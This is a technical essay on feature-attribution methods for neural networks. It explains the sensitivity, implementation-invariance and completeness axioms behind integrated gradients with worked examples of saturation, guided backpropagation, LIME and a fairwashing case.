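# Sensitivity, Implementation Invariance and Completeness: The Axioms Behind Integrated Gradients

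## The attribution problem and the case for axioms

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in many numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and outputs one, such as its score for the label "fireboat". An attribution method assigns each input number a share of that output, and a share can be negative. For images, the shares usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. Engineers use these maps to work out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis.

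Many attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed judging them by axioms, general conditions that any sound method ought to meet. They then used the axioms to arrive at integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's slope along a straight line between two inputs.

### Sharing out an output

The model is a function F of n features, and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input whose output needs explaining. A second input, the baseline x', is the point of comparison. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define F with outputs between 0 and 1, like a classifier's score, but the arithmetic works for any real-valued function.

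The definition doesn't say what "contribution" means, which is the hard part. For a linear model, the meaning is fairly uncontroversial. Take F(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ and the input (4, 1), where the output is 10. Practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, which gives 8 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. These sum to 5, exactly the rise from the output of 5 at the baseline (0, 0). The constant 5 cancels because it is in both outputs. Without a baseline, dividing the whole output among the features means dividing the constant too. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) split it equally among the features of a linear model in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

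If we move the baseline to (1, 1), where the output is 4, each coefficient multiplies the feature's change from that baseline. x₁ then gets 2 × 3 = 6, and x₂ gets 0 because its value is the same as at the baseline. The attribution of x₂ has changed from −3 to 0, even though the model and the input are the same as before. This is because an attribution always explains the difference between the model's output for the input and its output at the baseline.

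Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. They use a black image for object recognition and replace each word with a vector of zeros for text. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), who developed the rival method DeepLIFT, call the baseline a reference. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, they say that a user choosing one should ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, one reference they used was the expected background frequencies of the four letters, rather than zeros.

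### Slopes and networks

A neural network has no fixed coefficient for each feature. The closest equivalent is a partial derivative, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients and is the same for every input, but in a network it varies with the input.

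Networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function. In image networks that function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

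The chain rule says that when one function feeds into another, their slopes multiply. Suppose f(x) = 4 × ReLU(2x − 1). At x = 3 the ReLU receives 5 and is on, so the slope of f is 4 × 1 × 2 = 8. At x = 0 it receives −1 and is off, so the slope is 4 × 0 × 2 = 0. If a feature can reach the output by several routes, the products for the separate routes add up. Backpropagation computes this sum efficiently by working back from the output through the layers, multiplying slopes as it goes. One backward pass yields the partial derivatives for every feature.

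### The methods in use by 2017

The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the explanation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reasoned that a network is approximately linear near a given image, with the gradient as its coefficients. Their maps show the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel. Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, as practitioners do with the coefficients of linear models. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe this product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero, so the method implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

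Leave-one-out removes a feature, or sets it to its baseline value, then runs the model again and records the change in the output. It needs no derivatives, but it requires one run of the model for every feature. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, similarly moved a grey square across photographs. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from sentences and single dimensions from word vectors, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

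Most of the remaining methods are backpropagation with a rule changed. Zeiler and Fergus also built deconvolutional networks, which trace a unit's activity back to the pixels. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, a variant that gave sharper pictures. Both methods differ from ordinary backpropagation at the ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal through if the unit was on during the forward pass. A deconvolutional network passes only positive signals, whether or not the unit was on, and guided backpropagation passes a signal only if it is positive and the unit was on.

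| Input to the ReLU, forward pass | Signal arriving, backward pass | Backpropagation passes on | Deconvolutional network passes on | Guided backpropagation passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues point out that neither of the altered rules computes a true gradient.

Bach and colleagues' layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer. It divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, and keeps the total the same down to the pixels. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it compares each unit's activity with its baseline value and uses the ratio of two finite changes instead of the derivative used in backpropagation.

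### Why testing the maps was not enough

These methods can produce quite different attributions for the same prediction. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The obvious remedy is to test the methods and keep the best.

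In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) designed what became the standard test of heatmaps. They divided an image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked them by heatmap score, and replaced them with random values, highest-ranked first, until they had replaced 100 squares (15.7% of the image). If the heatmap is good, the classifier's score should fall fast. On 5,040 images from each of three collections, LRP did best, followed by deconvolutional networks and then gradients.

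Samek and colleagues ran the same classifier on two of the collections. On MIT Places, which had supplied its training images, gradient maps beat a random ordering of the squares, at least at first. On SUN397, they did worse than random. Samek and colleagues suggested that the SUN397 images were unlike the training data, so the derivatives came from a region where the network had not been properly trained. That may well be right, but it would mean that the poor score was at least partly due to the network, even though it counted against the method in the test.

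The deletion step has a similar flaw, and this one bothered the Google group. A photograph with its most important patches scrambled or blacked out is not a natural image, so the score may drop because the deleted pixels mattered or because the network has never seen a picture like it. The group had run the test in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), an earlier version of the work. They blacked out the top 5,000 pixels, about 10%, in each of 150 images, and the score fell more when integrated gradients ranked the pixels than when plain gradients did. They attached the same warning to this favourable result. It also needs care because black was the baseline for integrated gradients, so the test removed pixels in just the way the method assumes.

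Deletion can still be informative when the score does not fall. In the 2016 paper, a network recognised a "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the group blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. The unnaturalness of the altered image does not easily explain that rise, and the group concluded that the gradient was highlighting the wrong pixels. This is only one picture, though, and it does not provide a general way to rank methods.

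Another test, which requires no deletion, measures how much of the attribution falls inside boxes that people have drawn around the objects in a set of images. On 82 of 100 images, integrated gradients put a larger share inside the box than plain gradients did. But a network may correctly use evidence outside the box, so a map that covers the object neatly may match what a person considers evidence and not what the network used. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which is decent evidence for a butterfly. Samek and colleagues had earlier made the same point with a handwritten 3, where the missing strokes on the left help distinguish it from an 8.

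Suppose the attribution map for the butterfly image highlights a leaf. The network may rely on leaves, in which case the map is correct and the model may be at fault, or it may ignore the leaf, in which case the method has misplaced the credit. Blacking out the leaf doesn't settle the question, because if the score falls, the black patch itself could be the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated errors in the attribution method from errors in the model and effects of the altered data, but they did not prove that no such test can exist.

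Later work offers partial solutions. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes artificial images of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds. Every class has the same distribution of backgrounds, so only the shape's pixels can distinguish the classes. This provides a right answer to check against, but only for networks trained on such images. For real photographs, the paper calls the right answer "fundamentally ill-defined". To keep an altered picture realistic, a tester can fill a region with generated content or with pixels from a matching source image instead of blanking it, according to *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026). Even so, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes deletion curves as a standard benchmark, while citing evidence that the unnatural images produced by deletion distort the rankings. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) still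 calls for a measure that exposes the weaknesses of the attribution method rather than those of the network.

### What an axiom does

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) avoids the problem by judging methods against axioms. An axiom here is a condition that a method must satisfy for every function F, every input and every baseline. Checking it takes no test images and no human judgement about where the evidence lies, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a method fails it.

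A method that gave all the credit to the feature with the largest value would be wrong even for a simple model. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₂, with input (5, 1) and baseline (5, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 and only x₂ has changed, but the method credits only x₁ because it is larger. The error must come from the method, since F is fully known and no one has tampered with the data.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method. This claim is a little strong, because the approach rules out only the faults that someone has stated as an axiom. A counterexample on a two-feature function also does not show how often the fault occurs in a trained network with thousands of inputs.

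The framework came from economics. Economists had studied how to divide the cost of a shared project when the total depends on how much each party demands, and had worked out which rules of division satisfy which conditions of fairness. The same mathematics applies to attribution if features replace the parties, the model's output replaces the cost, and the baseline replaces zero demand. Cost shares must add up to the total because the bill has to be paid, but that reason doesn't apply to the numbers in a heatmap, so requiring them to add up needs a separate justification.

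The three axioms, in plain words:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give equal outputs for every possible input must get identical attributions, however different they are inside.
- **Completeness:** the attributions must add up to F(x) − F(x'), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

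The linear recipe, coefficient times change, satisfies all three axioms. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call only sensitivity and implementation invariance "fundamental". They introduce completeness later, as a property of integrated gradients, and credit the developers of DeepLIFT and LRP with having already recognised it as desirable.

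## Sensitivity, and why plain gradients fail it

Plain gradients break the axiom of sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues label it Sensitivity(a), because they later add a part (b). A method satisfies Sensitivity(a) if the following holds for every function F, every input x and every baseline x':

> If x and x' differ in exactly one feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x'), then aᵢ ≠ 0.

Sensitivity is hard to dispute. If only one feature changed and the output changed too, that feature must explain the difference, so giving it an attribution of zero must be wrong.

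### A function that flattens

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. At the baseline the ReLU receives 1, so f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0. At the input it receives −1 and outputs 0, so f(2) = 1 − 0 = 1. The output changes and x is the only feature, so Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for x. But by the chain rule, the gradient at x = 2 is (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0, where the middle factor is the slope of the ReLU at −1. Gradient times input is then 2 × 0 = 0, so both methods fail Sensitivity.

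The function equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on, so min(1, x) is a shorter way to write it. With the baseline still at 0, other inputs give:

| Input x | f(x) − f(0) | Gradient at x | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient times input is exactly right until x passes 1. It then drops to zero, even though the feature has had its full effect. The cause is saturation, which means the output has flattened near the input, so the gradient is close to zero even when the feature matters.

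Shrikumar and colleagues had described the problem a year earlier, with a small network whose two inputs are both −1 and have references of 0. The output is 0.1, compared with 0.5 at the reference, because a ReLU that had a value of 2 at the reference is now off. Yet both gradients are 0. The researchers add that sigmoid and tanh units flatten gradually at high and low inputs, so their gradients are near zero there even when those inputs are very significant.

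### How often trained networks saturate

The one-ReLU function shows only that gradients can fail in this way. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues tested how common saturation was in practice, using Inception, Google's 22-layer image classifier. They took 30 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and dimmed each one by multiplying all its pixel values by a scale α between 0 (black) and 1 (the original). Then they plotted the score of the top label against α. The score levelled off for every photograph as α rose, and for most of them it did so by about α = 0.2.

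The curves flattened even for images whose final score was well below 1. The classifier's raw scores (its logits) flattened too, as did the activity of the intermediate layers, measured by its distance from the activity for the full-brightness image. The softmax, the final step that turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, therefore doesn't fully explain the flattening, even though a probability already near 1 has almost no room to rise.

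This surprised the group, because saturated gradients are known to hinder training, yet Inception was accurate. They suggested that the gradients of important features shrink only after the network has learned those features well, when the input is far from the decision boundary. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

A flat curve does not mean that every pixel has a derivative of zero, though. The curve shows what happens when all the pixels change together. Its slope at full brightness is

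x₁ ∂F/∂x₁ + x₂ ∂F/∂x₂ + … + xₙ ∂F/∂xₙ,

which is the sum of all the gradient-times-input attributions. Large positive and negative terms can cancel and leave a sum near zero. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that this does happen. They scaled 2,500 ImageNet images up from grey and recorded the point at which the logit had made 90% of its total change. On average this was at α = 0.280 for Inception-v3, 0.382 for ResNet-50 and 0.489 for VGG-19, so the early flattening was not peculiar to Google's network. In their example image, however, the size of the gradient stayed well above zero on the flat stretch. A gradient map of a saturated photograph may therefore show plenty of bright pixels, even though their effects mostly cancel.

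The softmax adds a separate effect. As Miglani and colleagues show, it multiplies the gradient of the top label's logit by S(1 − S), where S is the label's probability. For the "reflex camera" photograph, with its score of 0.9938, this factor is about 0.006. It shrinks every pixel's derivative by the same proportion, so it makes that part of the map fainter without changing the pattern. (The derivatives of the other labels' logits also enter the full gradient, and they can change the pattern.)

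The same photograph shows how saturation can affect a gradient map. Its high-gradient pixels lay mostly outside the camera, in areas that the group could black out without lowering the score. When they recomputed the gradient for the blacked-out picture, most of the high-gradient pixels were still outside the camera. In the dimmed copies with low values of α, where the score was still climbing, the pixels on the camera had the largest gradients. The region above the camera gained importance only as α increased.

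The 2016 paper also tested a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a target. Scaling the features of 25 active molecules revealed only a small flat region, from about α = 0.9 to 1. The paper then tested a language model by scaling its word vectors, and nearly all the curves were flat near α = 1. In one example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". The word "more" is the obvious clue, but its gradient score was −0.0009, and none of the other three words scored above 0.0054.

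Attention layers are another source of saturation in current language models. To gather information from earlier text, an attention layer gives each position a raw attention score. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the values stored at the positions. Suppose three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we remove the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove the scores of both the first and second positions.

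Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show what it does to the gradient. Let z be the model's output, aⱼ the raw score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the derivative of z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

In the example, g is (1, 1, 0), so the derivative for the first score is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0. Backpropagation then misses any influence a word has through that score. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and the dataset. The counts depend on the thresholds they chose for deciding when two positions contribute equally.

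According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), Edin's group considers saturated attention a major reason why gradient-based attribution fails in language models. Their own results give that view limited support. Their method corrects backpropagation in three places, and they tested removing each correction. With a small Llama model on BoolQ, a set of questions, removing the softmax correction lowered the method's score on one test of faithfulness only from 0.69 to 0.68. Removing the correction for layer normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, lowered it to 0.36. Saturated attention is clearly common, but in this case it mattered much less than the gradient's flaw at layer normalisation.

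### Guided backpropagation, deconvolutional networks and LIME

Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks change the way a signal passes back through a ReLU, but they don't cure the problem. Both discard negative signals. Sundararajan and colleagues show the result with the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),

which they also use to test implementation invariance. Take the input (3, 1) and the baseline (3, 0). The output is ReLU(3 − 1 − 1) = 1 at the input and ReLU(3 − 1 − 0) = 2 at the baseline. Only x₂ differs, so it must get a non-zero attribution.

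The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 at the output. The outer ReLU receives 1 and is on, so the signal passes through unchanged. The inner ReLU(x₂) enters the sum with a minus sign, so the signal that reaches it is −1. Ordinary backpropagation passes this on, giving x₂ the correct derivative of −1. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks both replace it with 0. The signal reaching ReLU(x₂) is never positive at any input, so both methods always give x₂ an attribution of zero in this network, even where the plain gradient works.

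The main text of "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives a different reason for the failure, which is that both methods send a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on. This is true of guided backpropagation, but deconvolutional networks pass a positive signal back even when the ReLU is off. The argument about negative signals, which is in the appendix, covers both methods. It also applies to 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the ReLU again has a minus sign in front of it, so both methods give x zero at every input, including 0.5, where the gradient is 1.

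LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It runs the network on many altered versions of the input, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model as the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the altered versions reach beyond the flat region. Suppose we explain min(1, x) at x = 2 and sample values between 1.5 and 2.5. Every output is 1, so the best-fitting line is flat and x gets an attribution of zero. If we sample between 0 and 4 instead, the line slopes upwards and x gets a positive attribution. The result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

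This objection is weaker for a version of LIME that Sarpong and Commey describe, which fits a linear model to inputs with some features switched to reference values. If only one feature differs from its reference, switching it changes the output from F(x) to F(x'), and an ordinary linear fit will attribute that change to the feature. Sensitivity is still not guaranteed in general, because a fit that penalises non-zero coefficients can set the coefficient for a small effect to zero.

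### How little the axiom requires

Sensitivity(a) only rules out an attribution of zero, and only in one kind of case. A method that gave every feature an attribution of 1, whatever the model and input, would satisfy it. That method would also be implementation invariant, so it would meet both axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues call fundamental, even though its attributions would be useless as explanations.

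Sensitivity(a) also does not require the attribution to have the right sign. Let F(x) = x(3 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 2, but the function peaks at x = 1.5, and its slope at x = 2 is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. Gradient times input therefore gives x an attribution of −2, although the output changes by +2. Because −2 is not zero, this case does not violate Sensitivity(a).

Gradients can also get the size of an attribution badly wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so F(x) = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.001 the output has risen by only 0.001 from a baseline of 0, but the slope is 1, so gradient times input gives 10.001, about ten thousand times too much. Underestimates matter more for saturation. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth example in which the output changes by 0.993 and the gradient is 0.034. (The function 1 − e^(−5x) has these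 values for an input of 1 and a baseline of 0.) The attribution is far too small, but it satisfies Sensitivity because it isn't zero. Many real networks flatten gradually like this, so the practical problem with gradients is broader than the one the axiom covers.

The axiom also does not apply when several features differ from the baseline. Replace x in the one-ReLU function with the sum of two features, i₁ + i₂, and it becomes min(1, i₁ + i₂), an example that Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate saturation. Let the input be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out gives:

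- for i₁: F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0
- for i₂: F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0

Either feature alone is enough to bring the output to 1, so removing just one makes no difference. Edin and colleagues compare this kind of situation to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. If we judge each soldier by whether the prisoner would have lived without his shot, neither appears responsible.

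Yet leave-one-out satisfies Sensitivity(a). If x and x' differ only in feature i, setting that feature to its baseline value turns x into x', so its attribution is F(x) − F(x'), which is not zero when the outputs differ. The two zeros at (1, 1) do not violate the axiom, because it does not apply when two features differ. Completeness fails there, since it requires the attributions to add up to 1. Leave-one-out is therefore an example of a method that satisfies Sensitivity(a) without satisfying completeness. Sarpong and Commey mistakenly give plain gradients as an example, but plain gradients fail Sensitivity(a) on the one-ReLU function.

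Sensitivity(a) applies only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature, so it places no direct constraint on the heatmap for a typical photograph. A 224 by 224 colour image, the size that Inception takes, contains 150,528 numbers, and in a typical photograph almost all of them differ from a black baseline. The axiom is still a useful check, because there is little reason to trust a method with thousands of features if it gets the one-feature case wrong. But passing that check is weak evidence that a particular heatmap is right.

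### Features that do nothing

Sundararajan and colleagues add a complementary axiom, Sensitivity(b), which requires that aᵢ = 0 for every input and every baseline if F does not depend on feature i. This means that changing the feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Economists who study cost sharing call this condition "dummy", after a participant whose demand never affects the cost.

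Sensitivity(b) rules out a method that gives every feature an attribution of 1. A method that gives every feature 0 would satisfy it but fail Sensitivity(a). Gradients, gradient times input and leave-one-out all satisfy Sensitivity(b), because a feature with no effect has a derivative of zero everywhere and removing it doesn't change the output.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks fail this axiom too. An example is the function F(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁), built with two separate ReLUs that both receive x₁. The ReLU terms cancel, so the output is always x₂. At x₁ = 1, ordinary backpropagation sends 1 back through one ReLU and −1 through the other, for a total of 0. The altered rules keep the 1 and discard the −1, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1 even though it has no effect on the output. Real networks rarely cancel this neatly, but they contain positive and negative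 routes from the same pixel, and these rules leave some of them out of the attribution.

The two parts of the sensitivity axiom leave many cases uncovered, because Sensitivity(a) is about one pair of inputs while Sensitivity(b) is about the whole function. For example, min(1, x) equals 1 at both the baseline x = 2 and the input x = 3, so Sensitivity(a) does not apply. The function does depend on x at lower values, so Sensitivity(b) does not apply either, and x could get any attribution. Both parts also allow any attributions for min(1, i₁ + i₂) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), so the two features could get 0 and 0, ½ and ½, or 100 and −100.

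### The case for gradients

The usual defence of gradients is that they measure the effect of a very small change to the input. At x = 2, such a change has no effect on min(1, x), so a gradient of zero is correct. It looks like an error only if we read it as x's contribution to the rise from the baseline.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make this distinction with a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years:

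C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar is best spent on the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much. This is a local attribution, and it is the same whatever the investor already holds. Suppose she has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. With a baseline of zero, the first contributed $105,000 of her $115,000 final capital and the second contributed $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call this a global attribution. It reverses the ranking, but both attributions are correct. Saturation doesn't explain the reversal, because the model is linear.

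The word "global" can mislead, because it often refers to explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs. Here, local and global attributions both explain a single output, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. They differ in the size of the change they consider. The textbook notes that the mathematics of small changes is well understood, and that they need no reference value, which is hard to choose. Their disadvantage is that they show only what happens when the input barely moves.

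The defence that gradients answer a local question therefore works for the plain gradient but not for gradient times input. The plain gradient has no baseline, and someone who uses it to study small changes isn't claiming anything about contributions. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value introduces an implicit baseline of zero, so Ancona and colleagues class gradient times input as a global method. It gives the right contributions in the investment example but the wrong one for min(1, x) at x = 2.

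Blacking out the pixels to the left of the camera did no harm, which is good evidence that they contributed little to the label "reflex camera". But the experiment doesn't show that the gradient was wrong, because the gradient describes small changes and blacking out a region is a large one. Slightly altering those pixels may well have moved the score more than slightly altering any others.

Local answers are useful for some purposes. Ancona and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel. But they think an explanation should usually measure the effect of a feature's presence, which is the global question. Shrikumar and colleagues likewise regard the lack of a reference as a limitation of gradients, since a gradient doesn't show how the output behaves over a range of inputs. A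 doctor who wants to know what in a scan led to a diagnosis has little interest in the effect of slightly brightening one pixel.

The opposite mistake is to use a global attribution to answer a local question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this is common. One of their examples is a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would improve the model's prediction. They studied methods that satisfy completeness and treat each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. They proved that, for reasonably flexible models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at questions about how the output behaves near the input.

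If a function F of one feature x has F(0) = 0 and F(2) = 1, then with a baseline of 0, completeness forces the attribution of x at 2 to be 1. This holds whether F is rising, falling or flat at 2, so we need the gradient there, not the attribution, to predict the effect of a small increase in x. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers the worst case over all models in a class, and a trained network may behave better, but they also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

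The gradient is limited too, because it describes only infinitesimal changes, and most people who ask what would happen if a feature changed mean a larger change. At x = 2, the gradient of min(1, x) is zero, even though lowering x to 0.5 would halve the output. For a specific question like this, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The loan applicant could enter a higher credit score and see what the model predicts.

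## Implementation invariance, and whether it should be required

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, but they satisfy the other axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call fundamental. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for every possible input. Let A(x, x', F) be the attributions that a method gives for input x, baseline x' and network F. The method satisfies implementation invariance if, for every pair of functionally equivalent networks F and G,

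> A(x, x', F) = A(x, x', G) for every input x and every baseline x'.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) restates the condition as a requirement that attributions depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs. Economists who divide costs never needed to state this rule, because they start from the cost function itself. A network, however, is a function together with one particular way of computing it, and a method that passes numbers back through the layers can be affected by both.

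### Networks that compute the same function

The easiest way to make an equivalent network is to reorder the hidden units in a layer, moving each unit's weights along with it. The next layer then adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

Another way is to rescale a ReLU unit. Since ReLU(2z) = 2 × ReLU(z), doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. This turns 4 × ReLU(2x − 1) into 2 × ReLU(4x − 2), and at x = 3 both equal 20. Any positive factor works in place of 2.

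Engineers also make equivalent networks on purpose. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a mean μ from each unit's value and divides by a standard deviation σ, and both numbers stay constant once training ends. If the layer before it computes wx + b, the result is

(wx + b − μ)/σ = (w/σ)x + (b − μ)/σ,

which a single layer can compute with a new weight and bias. For w = 3, b = 1, μ = 4 and σ = 2, that layer computes 1.5x − 1.5. Folding the two layers into one makes the network faster and leaves its outputs alone. (Layer normalisation can't be folded in this way, because it computes a new mean and standard deviation for every input.)

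Sundararajan and colleagues use a less obvious pair, which consists of f, the network on which guided backpropagation failed sensitivity, and a new network, g:

- f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so f and g are equal. When x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives a negative number in f and at most zero in g, so both outputs are 0. The networks still differ internally, since at (0, 0) the outer ReLU receives −1 in f and 0 in g.

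### Why gradients pass

The partial derivative of F with respect to a feature is the limit of

[F(x with the feature raised by h) − F(x)] / h

as h shrinks to zero. Only outputs of F appear in this formula, so two networks with the same outputs everywhere have the same derivatives wherever those exist. Backpropagation does use the weights and the hidden units, but the chain rule guarantees that the product of the slopes equals the derivative, whichever intermediate steps the network takes. For the rescaled unit at x = 3, the product is 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 before the change and 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 after it. For f and g at (3, 1), backpropagation gives (1, −1) in both cases.

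Gradient times input and integrated gradients inherit implementation invariance because they use nothing from inside the network except its gradients. Leave-one-out is also implementation invariant because it uses only the network's outputs.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks violate implementation invariance because they credit x₁ in the earlier example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁), but give it 0 in a network that computes x₂ directly, where x₁ has no route to the output. DeepLIFT and LRP violate it because they replace derivatives with finite changes, for which the chain rule does not generally hold.

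### The argument for the axiom

The case that Sundararajan and colleagues make for implementation invariance can be set out in four steps:

1. An attribution divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs.
2. The output for any input depends only on the function that the network computes.
3. Training may settle on any of several sets of weights that compute the same function, depending on where it starts.
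4. So the attributions should be the same for all of those sets.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, but step 4 doesn't quite follow from them. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the everyday definition of credit doesn't refer to implementation, but credit could still depend on implementation.

Suppose now that the second soldier in the firing squad shoots only if the first doesn't. The prisoner still dies if either soldier is willing to shoot, so the function from willingness to death is the same as before. But when both are willing, most people would say that the first soldier killed him, because only the first soldier fired. Blame here depends on the process. The argument therefore needs the further premise that credit should depend only on how the output varies with the inputs, which is reasonable for an attribution method but optional.

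Step 3 gives a practical reason for making that choice, although two training runs usually produce networks that compute slightly different functions, so the axiom doesn't apply to them. Folding a normalisation layer is a better example. If an engineer folds the layer before releasing a medical model, every diagnosis stays the same, so it would be hard to justify telling a doctor that different parts of the scan were now responsible.

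### Equal on the data, different elsewhere

The axiom covers only networks that are equal on all inputs, including inputs that nobody will ever see. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, showed how much this leaves open. In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a model that discriminates against women:

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

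where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. For a man with an income of 1 in the model's units, gradient times input gives:

| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
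| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1 |

Gender accounted for nine-tenths of the original score, but in the altered model it appears negligible next to the two financial features. A completeness check doesn't detect the manipulation, because the attributions in both rows add up to 1.

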